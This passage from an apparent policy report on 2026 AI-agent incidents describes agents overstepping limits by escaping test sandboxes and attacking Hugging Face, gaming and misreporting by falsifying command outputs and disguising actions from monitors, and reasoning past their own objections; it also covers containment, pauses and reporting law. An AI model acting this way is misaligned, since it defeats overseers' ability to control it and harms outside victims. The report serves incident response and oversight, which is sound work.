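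Developers also decide what to search for and publish. The Hugging Face case makes it hard to believe that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new models, as some commentators mentioned by the law firm Pinsent Masons suspected. The victim reported the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's own report describes alerts that its staff mishandled. Caution is still warranted because nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents remain undiscovered. METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log them systematically and open the worst to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The logs would also have to include the total number of tasks to support an estimate of risk in ordinary use.

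### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Investigators learned much of what they know about these incidents from this reasoning. For example, Anthropic could see that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real system because the model wrote it down. Developers can also have another model read the reasoning as it appears, and OpenAI is extending this monitoring to all work in which its models use tools.

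But a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what the model believed. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, but its later reasoning rejected that conclusion. A reader can't easily tell whether this was an honest mistake or an excuse for continuing. AISI also couldn't say with certainty when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

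Models may also become less frank in their recorded reasoning. METR found that the agents at OpenAI worked hard to disguise their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it. Another reason may be that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. If training punished suspicious thoughts, a model might learn to stop writing them down without changing what it does.

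The record of actions that accompanies an agent's reasoning can also be wrong. METR found clear evidence in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, that an agent had falsified what a command did or returned. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR's account is more convincing because METR counted the cases and describes one in detail, although the two organizations may have looked at different logs. All the alterations METR noticed were small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out having missed subtler ones.

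More capable models will make uninstructed actions harder to detect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026, and such a model might find flaws in the software that stores and checks its reasoning. Developers testing such a model should therefore compare its reasoning with evidence from systems it can't reach, such as separately stored network logs. In July, AISI's first warning came from network traffic, and Hugging Face's own records helped identify OpenAI's agents.

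### Tracing an action to its developer

Hugging Face could tell from the attack that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model the agent ran on. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days after the public disclosure.

The two companies identified the agents by combining their evidence, which made them much more certain than either could have been alone. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. It contacted Hugging Face and learned that the company had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation.

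Both companies were willing to cooperate and already did business with each other. The agents in the Hugging Face case worked through other people's machines and accounts, so a hospital in Nairobi that suffered a similar attack might see only the address of a rented server in another country. The hospital could ask the server's owner for records but couldn't force the owner to provide them. Kenyan police might need to send a formal request to that country's authorities, and the records might lead to a second company in a third country. If three such requests took two months each, the process would take six months, and a company that keeps its logs for 90 days would have deleted them by then.

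The evidence may also point to innocent people. OpenAI's agents used credentials belonging to real Hugging Face users, so an investigator who looked only at account names would have suspected those users first. The fake identities in AISI's case could have similarly misled investigators into looking for people who didn't exist.

Even when the victim knows who operated the agent, it may not know who developed the model. In the Munich example, the supplier in Singapore would see the manufacturing group's name on the 40 orders, but not which model had placed them. The supplier would have to ask the group, which might refer it to the reseller, and the reseller might be the only one able to contact the developer.

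In all three July cases, the organisation that ran the test made or completed the identification. Developers can make it easier for victims to start an identification themselves by publishing a contact that staff monitor day and night, in several languages, and by keeping a searchable record of the internet addresses and accounts their agents use. A victim could then send a few details from its logs and get a quick answer without handing over confidential data. A negative answer would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because the developer's records may not include every machine or account that an agent took over.

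## Planning how to stop, limit and restore a service

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a test run. Two weeks later, agents in the same series of tests broke into Hugging Face. Such decisions are easier if a developer has settled beforehand who may stop what. This matters because it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, warns In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies. It recommends a short-term containment plan for every system before deployment.

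### How much to switch off

A developer that serves businesses in several countries could start from a plan like this one:

| What stops | Trigger | Who may decide | Harm from stopping | Test for restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | It leaves its task, or its monitor fails | An automatic rule or the engineer on call | Half-finished work | It repeats the task within its limits |
| A tool, such as payments | Agents or attackers misuse it | The engineer on call | Every agent that needs the tool stalls | The tool refuses the harmful action |
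| A customer | A stolen key, or strong evidence of misuse | An investigator | The customer's own users lose service | New credentials, and a reviewer clears the account |
| A region | A government order, or a safeguard that fails in the local language | The head of legal affairs or of security | Everyone there loses access, including hospitals | The authority's written permission, or a passed local test |
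| A model version | The same dangerous fault at unrelated customers | A senior executive on call | Software built on the model breaks worldwide | The corrected version passes the test that exposed the fault |
| A training run | The model escapes its test environment, or lacks safeguards its abilities require | The head of research or of security, each alone | Lost computing time, a later release | Engineers verify containment, and senior leadership accepts the remaining risk |

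In the Munich example, the developer or its customer could block the ordering tool and let the agent keep comparing prices. If agents at three unrelated companies placed false orders on the same day, the cause would more likely be the model, and stopping those agents one at a time would leave many others running. A developer that doesn't yet know the cause should stop more than seems necessary, then narrow the stop as evidence comes in. The safety institute Japan AISI warns that companies that can't see how far an incident has spread may suspend a whole system unnecessarily, so good records also make smaller stops possible.

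Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent, because agents can reach many tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop raised this problem. The developer also has to revoke the agent's credentials, but can revoke only those it knows about. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) describes service accounts, keys and access tokens that AI systems create and that never appear in incident responders' inventories.

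Saul leads the Amazon cloud team that helps customers with security incidents, and he has seen improvised stops do more damage than the attacker. Killing an agent can corrupt data that other systems rely on, and going back to an older model can break services built for the newer one. He recommends writing down the options for each component, what each would cost the business, and who may accept that cost. But if more expensive stops need more senior approval, the most widely used model, which can also do the most harm, becomes the hardest to stop. A time limit would help by letting the on-call engineer stop the model alone if, for example, the executive doesn't answer within 15 minutes.

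Workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An agent that acts every five seconds, for example, takes 180 actions in 15 minutes. Developers should therefore automate stops for single agents and tools, where a false alarm does little harm, and let people decide whether to stop a region or model version.

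A developer may have to stop a training run because of what the model is able to do, even if no incident has occurred. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards even during development. A company that found a Critical ability halfway through training would have to stop if it lacked those safeguards.

### Fallback models and notice to customers

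A fallback model is an older or weaker model that takes over when the main one is unavailable. It is useful only if it isn't affected by the same problem. Switching to an older model may solve a problem with the new model's behaviour, but it won't help if someone has stolen an administrator password that gives access to both. The older model may also remain available if an order names only the new one, though probably not if the order is against the developer.

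The replacement model also has to work in the customer's software. An older model may misread instructions written for the newer one or use a tool incorrectly. Customers should test the switch before they need it, and the developer should keep the fallback running at a low level so that it can handle the extra traffic when customers switch. Some customers are better off using no model. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records can have staff read the full records for a day, which is slower but safer than relying on a weaker model that omits allergies.

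Developers can give months of notice for a planned withdrawal. In an emergency, they should send the first message within about an hour, through a channel that doesn't depend on the failed service. They should tell customers what stopped and when, whether the fallback is running, and when to expect the next message. Customers also need to know whether to distrust work the model has already done. If a bank's agent had been altering files for two days before the stop, the bank would have to check the transactions from those two days even after the service returned.

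Notifying customers about an outage can conflict with an investigation. If the developer is still tracing a criminal's accounts, a detailed public message could alert the criminal. The developer can tell customers that the service is down and what to do about it, then explain the cause later.

### Evidence and restart under the US agencies' practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on 16 October with ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting control incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that the guidance is mainly for companies that train and test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Under the guidance, operators preparing a test should give agents only the access they need, set up infrastructure that will be discarded after one use,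 and allow connections only to approved addresses. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in these controls.

The guidance recommends shutting down affected agents automatically and pausing similar ones. A monitor that fails or shows signs of tampering also triggers these steps. This is sensible because a company that can't see what an agent is doing has no reason to assume it is behaving well.

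#### Keeping the evidence

Stopping a service can destroy the evidence of what went wrong, especially if the machines are automatically erased after each test. National Law Review reports that operators should preserve the model's weights, saved versions from earlier in training, the test environment and the network logs, as far as the investigation requires. They should also keep records of actions that the controls rejected. These records can help investigators tell whether an agent reached an address by accident or after trying 200 forbidden ones.

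The logs should be timestamped and resist tampering. One common method gives every entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes the fingerprints calculated for it and every later entry, so the latest fingerprint will no longer match a copy kept on a separate machine. The method can't detect an entry that was false when the agent wrote it, so it doesn't replace separately stored records.

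People should verify the key facts, and any AI system that helps them should come from a different model family than the models being investigated. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not meet the second standard because it relied heavily on one of the two models involved.

Investigators then look for the root cause. In the visa case that Hoefer recounts, the immediate cause was a practice form that didn't load. Repairing only the form would have left the model able to reach the real site the next time a page failed. Two deeper causes were the open internet connection and the model's readiness to replace a practice site with a live one.

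#### Testing before restart

The company should rebuild its systems from verified versions, and fix or report the flaws the agent used. It should then check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. Senior leaders should agree to restart only if they find the remaining risk acceptable, and the company should document that risk.

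OpenAI's restart on 7 July would probably have failed this review, because its incident leaders still didn't know about the agents' message board. A replay tests only the route the agent took last time. If that route is closed, the agent may look for another, so the company should also have people and other agents attack the new controls.

Incidents during training need extra care because the model may learn from them. If an agent earned a high score by breaking out, continuing training from that point could strengthen the habit. If the company penalises only the break-outs it catches, the model may learn to hide them. The agencies recommend what they call training-safe recovery, which should avoid both effects. A company could go back to a version saved before the incident and remove the opportunity to cheat, but it may not know when the habit began.

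#### Objections to the practices

TechRadar's contributor objects that the practices serve AI companies and leave out the outsiders whose systems agents enter. He also points out that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, the machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. This omission matters to any company that runs agents, because the guidance recommends revoking credentials after an incident, and a company that never monitored how agents used them may not know which ones to revoke.

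Keeping so much evidence can conflict with privacy rules and a company's schedule for deleting data, and National Law Review advises resolving any conflict before an incident. Hoefer warns that a frank report may also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. Lawyers may therefore want to direct the investigation so that its findings stay confidential, which would make it harder for other developers to learn from them.

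### Loss of control beyond one company

In a 2025 report for RAND, Somani and colleagues found that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They warned that firewalls and malware detection might not be enough, and that containment could fail if a system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

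Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes a more detailed scheme. It distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as a chain reaction among AI systems that trade faster than people can follow, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system deliberately resists its operators. It also uses three classes to describe how much infrastructure the response has to disrupt.

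| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Automatic shut-offs, isolation, human approval of actions | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI countermeasures |
| 1: significant restrictions | National emergency shutdowns of AI systems, network separation | Cutting networks and computing power, with international help |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

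For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. If the breaker fails, the system should disconnect by default. Against an adversary, he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A contained system might have hidden copies of itself, so restoring its network too early could restart the incident. After either kind of incident, he recommends restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" for diagnosis.

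The classes only partly fill the gap that Somani and colleagues identified. Class 1 covers incidents severe enough to merit significant restrictions, which doesn't help an official decide whether a particular incident merits them. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries are grey. He also leaves detection and most of verification outside the framework, although a Class 2 shutdown could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people and would need extremely reliable confirmation.

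The incidents of 2026 were far milder than the catastrophes he has in mind, but they show how hard it can be to tell an accident from an adversary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began cooperating without anyone planning it, which resembles his accidental type, but they also disguised their actions, as an adversary would. Treating them as an accident would have been a reason for a quick reset, the mistake OpenAI made on 7 July. In unclear cases, a developer should stop the agents automatically, as for an accident, and restart them slowly, as if they were adversaries.

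### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. According to its *Path to Astra*, the two-week pause covered training for deployment, while the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

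OpenAI paused again on 20 September, stopping training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on 1 October.

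One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. An attacker could use the flaw to run code on other people's machines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February but had not released a new version. OpenAI's disclosure led them to release one, so this pause also made companies unconnected to OpenAI safer.

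OpenAI said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out an agent finding a route that is harder to exploit. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, separately reported flaws from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published on 22 October.

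During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, who had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a release keeps the public from using a model, but OpenAI would need a separate decision to stop its employees from using it.

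On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one advanced model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

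Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If the company finished such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would cover about 15% of the time between models, and the wait he recommended would cover at least two-thirds. He described the shorter wait as a first step that might be extended.

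#### What the pauses achieved

There is good evidence that the pauses gave companies time to find flaws. Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the total isn't enough to tell how many were serious or how many its staff would have found anyway. It is much harder to show that the pauses prevented incidents. OpenAI's August pause didn't prevent the escape in September, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pause.

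It is unclear how much pauses hurt the developers that make them. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, but the company gave no figure. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed untroubled by Anthropic's announcement. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news may have affected the price.

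Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. His view makes a short delay by one company easier to defend than a long one, but competitors can use the delay to catch up. OpenAI has called for common standards so that careful companies don't lose ground. There is no agreed standard yet for when a company must stop or may resume.

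### Two proposals to California

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to prepare recommendations on further safeguards for the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic answered on 15 October and OpenAI on 20 October. The Russian-language news report *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* compares their proposals.

Anthropic proposes letting the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model temporarily if an independent assessment confirms a risk of catastrophic harm. The suspension could cover public service, internal use or further development. A state-run fund would pay the assessors so they wouldn't depend on the company they examine. Anthropic also wants circuit breakers that can isolate a single agent, a customer, a deployment environment or a whole model.

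OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shut-off mechanisms and to use them when a threat arises. It avoids the word "switch" because no single button could stop every AI system. Depending on the case, a company might have to halt training, isolate an agent, cut off its tools or suspend a service. Cloud providers and companies that deploy models would be responsible for the parts they control. OpenAI notes that a developer can't always shut down independent copies of a model with downloadable weights.

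The companies largely agree on the mechanisms but differ on who can force a developer to use them. OpenAI's proposal creates a duty, but the developer would still be the first to judge whether a threat is serious enough, and OpenAI's staff misjudged this in June. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues that independent oversight should examine a developer's failure to act as well as the measures it takes.

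Anthropic's proposal provides an outside check but would be slow. An assessor has to confirm the risk, the attorney general has to file a case and a judge has to understand it, while an agent can do serious damage in an hour. A state court might also struggle to enforce its order against a foreign developer with no staff or assets in California. An attorney general facing election could also be tempted to pursue an unpopular company, although having to persuade a judge makes this harder.

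Each proposal also suits the company that made it. OpenAI's proposal would leave the first decision to the company. Anthropic's would require evidence and a hearing, after a letter caused the company to lose Fable 5 for more than two weeks. In June, however, Amodei had supported a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, so he does not want to limit governments to the courts in every case. California could adopt both proposals, using shut-off mechanisms in the first hours and going to court if a developer refuses to use them.

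### An order that bars some users

A political order can require a stop even if the model works perfectly. Suppose a government bars a class of users, such as the citizens of certain countries, with immediate effect. The developer has 10 million accounts and has verified 2 million of them as eligible, but 1% of these verifications are wrong. If it serves only the verified accounts, it still admits:

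2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000 barred accounts

To see what each choice costs, suppose also that 7 million of the 10 million accounts are really eligible.

| Choice | Barred accounts served | Eligible accounts cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone | 3,000,000 | 0 |
| Serve verified accounts only | 20,000 | 5,020,000 |
| Stop completely | 0 | 7,000,000 |

Partial service removes more than 99% of the barred accounts, but whether it is lawful depends on the wording of the order. It may be lawful if the order requires only reasonable steps to exclude barred users, or if the authority has approved the developer's method in writing. An order may also exempt named organisations whose accounts the developer can identify with confidence. In each case, the developer has to verify the relevant fact, such as citizenship.

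If the order forbids all access by the barred class, takes effect at once and allows no margin for error, the developer can comply only by stopping the service completely. If the service kept running, each of the 20,000 barred accounts could be a separate violation, and a second check that caught 95% of them would still leave 1,000. The developer's good intentions might reduce the penalty but wouldn't necessarily prevent one, because US export rules allow civil penalties even against a company that didn't know it was breaking them.

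The true number may also exceed 20,000 people, because one business account can serve thousands of users whom the developer has never identified, and some of them may be barred even if the account holder is eligible. Refusing people because of their nationality could also violate local discrimination law, even if the government that issued the order permits partial service.

When an order's wording is unclear, the developer should stop the named models for everyone, switch customers to a fallback the order doesn't cover, and ask the authority in writing whether it may serve verified accounts. It can then reopen access in groups, starting with those whose eligibility is easiest to prove. Verifying more accounts in advance would let the developer restore service to more people, but it would also admit more barred accounts by mistake. At the same error rate, 5 million verified accounts would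 include 50,000 barred ones, so either the authority would have to accept more mistakes or the developer would have to make its checks more accurate.

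## Reporting an incident to several authorities

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by email to a general public inbox. The press knew about it by 23 September. OpenAI later apologised and, according to Fischer and Presta, admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

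An early report can be useful even if it doesn't explain why the incident happened. To check their portal, Australian officials needed to know only which system the agent had entered, when, and whom they could call at OpenAI. The wish to wait is understandable, because early findings are often wrong. Even after weeks of investigation, OpenAI and METR disagreed about why agents had attacked Hugging Face.

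### From evidence to a corrected report

A developer that discovers such an event should first preserve the evidence, since stopping and resetting machines can erase it. It should then warn the people harmed, without waiting to work out which laws apply. A hospital, for example, can change its passwords or compare its records with a backup within hours, which an authority usually can't do for it. The developer should phone whoever runs the affected system and ask them to confirm that they received the warning. If it can't find the right person, the country's cyber emergency team can often pass the message on.

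Lawyers can meanwhile decide where the event must be reported. To do this, they need to know which model was involved, which countries the victims are in, whether anyone was hurt, and whether personal data leaked. If they decide that a law does not apply, they should write down why, because a new fact may later change the answer.

The preliminary notice can be a single page. It should cover what happened and when, which model was involved, what the developer has stopped, what it doesn't know yet, and when it will send an update. Every authority should get the same core text, because officials in different countries may compare what they received. If the developer finds a mistake, it should send every authority the correction and keep the old version.

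NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The document is a set of workshop slides, apparently from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its warning is a good argument against demanding a root cause in three days, but a much weaker one against demanding a page of known facts. The EU's Code of Practice already separates these two demands. Signatories send an initial report, update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California also lets developers amend a report after filing.

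### Where the time goes

During the 84 days in the Medicare case, OpenAI didn't know about the breach for nearly two months, then knew for about a month before telling Australia. The two delays have different causes, and a third may follow before the public hears anything.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Nearly two months, from 18 June to August | About a month, to 10 September | Less than two weeks |
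| False police tip (Anthropic) | 72 days, from 18 July to 28 September | Probably a week or less, to early October | A few days, to 9 October at the latest |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Nine days, from 11 to 20 July | At most about a day, to the European Commission | At most about a day |

According to Hoefer, the Philadelphia police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the false homicide tip. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic noticed the message. Under a law requiring notice within 72 hours of detection, the police would have heard at most a few days sooner, after they had already had the tip for more than ten weeks.

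Slow detection also allows an error to happen again. Anthropic's model submitted its 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. If somebody had caught the first ones in May and blocked the model's access to the live website, the model might not have submitted the August ones. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting the case to the government, because the department might not have traced the applications to an AI test.

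A reporting deadline that starts when a company detects an incident can give it a reason not to look. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A reporting law therefore works best when companies must also monitor for incidents.

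Publication of an incident can reasonably wait while other attackers could still exploit the flaw or the police are tracing a suspect, but neither reason justifies keeping the incident from the victim.

### What the laws count as reportable

| Rule | Reportable event | First notice due | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
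| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other harms | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 1 January 2026 |
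| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
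- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Developers send the ordinary report to the state's Office of Emergency Services and the 24-hour notice to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police.

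New York and Illinois give developers a fifth of the time California allows for reporting an incident, but they define incidents almost as narrowly, so the shorter deadline will mostly bring earlier reports of very rare events. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. The European code covers far more incidents, but only developers who signed it have promised to meet its deadlines. Companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, only have to meet the Act's vaguer requirement to report "without undue delay".

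The reporting period also starts at different times. Under the code, it starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and in California, it starts with the discovery of the incident. For New York, a careful developer should assume that the 72 hours begin when it has good reason to believe an incident occurred, even if its investigation hasn't confirmed it.

### Washington's requests

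No federal law in the United States generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes several older laws that may apply. A company listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information leak. The Federal Trade Commission could also act against a developer that advertised its safeguards while concealing known weaknesses in them.

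In October 2026 the government added two requests. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices, which include channels for sharing control incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

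Using these channels is voluntary. The task force said "must", but no federal statute clearly sets a deadline for complying or a penalty for refusing. A developer would still be unwise to ignore the demand, because doing so carries political risk. In June, Anthropic lost access to its best models partly because officials thought it had responded too slowly, and a company that keeps quiet about an incident gives officials similar grounds for complaint.

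The task force also seeks reports of jailbreaks and criminals' attacks on developers, which the agencies' channels don't cover.

### Hugging Face in California and Brussels

California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. This is consistent with the wording of SB 53, since the attack killed or injured nobody and its known damage was far below $1 billion.

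Only the clause on deception might have applied. The agents got around OpenAI's isolation and disguised what they were doing, in a test meant to measure hacking rather than whether they would deceive OpenAI. But the clause also requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One official could reasonably decide that an attempt to cheat on a test didn't show this. Another could argue that the clause was written for warnings like this one, in which hundreds of agents joined an attack they had called unethical.

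The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a European Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before these became public. If so, OpenAI notified the Commission within about a day of realizing its agents were involved in the attack, well within the code's five-day limit.

It is less clear that OpenAI had to report the attack, which doesn't easily fit any of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Commission guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches in that definition, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding. The code, which OpenAI had signed, explicitly includes cyberattacks. The same event could be reportable in Brussels but not in California, because the code covers the break-in itself, while SB 53 mostly requires a report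 only if someone is hurt.

The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover the incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as he believed had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another argument, from people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

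The official's argument makes sense as policy, because an attack does the same damage whether or not the model behind it is on sale. Whether the argument is legally correct is uncertain, and a court may have to decide. The exemption probably applies more clearly to the unreleased research model behind most of the agents than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers.

### What the AI Office has done

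By early December 2026, the AI Office's only formal step concerning OpenAI and Anthropic was to send requests for information. Several reports describe an EU investigation of the two companies, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the institution had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. That can't be right for all of them, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency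 measures*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

In a speech in Dublin in mid-October, Virkkunen described requests on the same three safety subjects. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Constantin's own outlet had not verified the report. Several outlets then wrote of an investigation.

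The Commission then seems to have asked the companies about the incidents themselves on Friday, 6 November. This date comes from Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon, although Bloomberg's sources place the request in October. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026) reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

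A request for information comes before formal proceedings. It must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn the company that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine. The office can send it as a simple request or through a formal decision. Mätzler's August requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic wasn't public.

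If the answers don't satisfy the office, it can evaluate a model itself. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission had not found that either company broke the Act. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Stolen weights on a Monday morning

Suppose a developer in San Francisco sells a model in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, and the model is large enough to fall under all four sets of rules. The company has signed the EU code, and its shares trade on an American exchange. At 09:00 on Monday, 1 March 2027, an engineer confirms that a thief copied the model's weights to an outside server over the weekend, though nobody has been hurt.

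The code counts stolen weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the company owes the AI Office a report within five days:

1 March + 5 days = Saturday, 6 March

If a day means exactly 24 hours, the deadline is 09:00 in San Francisco, or 18:00 in Brussels. Because it falls on a weekend, the company should send the report by Friday. The EU's general rules on time limits would move the deadline to the next working day, Monday, 8 March, but those rules apply to EU legal acts, and the code is voluntary.

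California doesn't require a report yet, because a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their 72-hour reporting periods haven't started either. If the company decides on Monday that the theft is material to investors, it must disclose the theft within four business days, by Friday, 5 March. The task force would want to be told at once. The theft isn't a control incident, because a person caused it, but it would have been one if an agent had copied the weights out without instructions.

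Now suppose the police call at 14:00 on Wednesday, 10 March. The thieves have used the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient has died as a result.

| Rule | Theft alone, known on 1 March at 09:00 | Death, known on 10 March at 14:00 |
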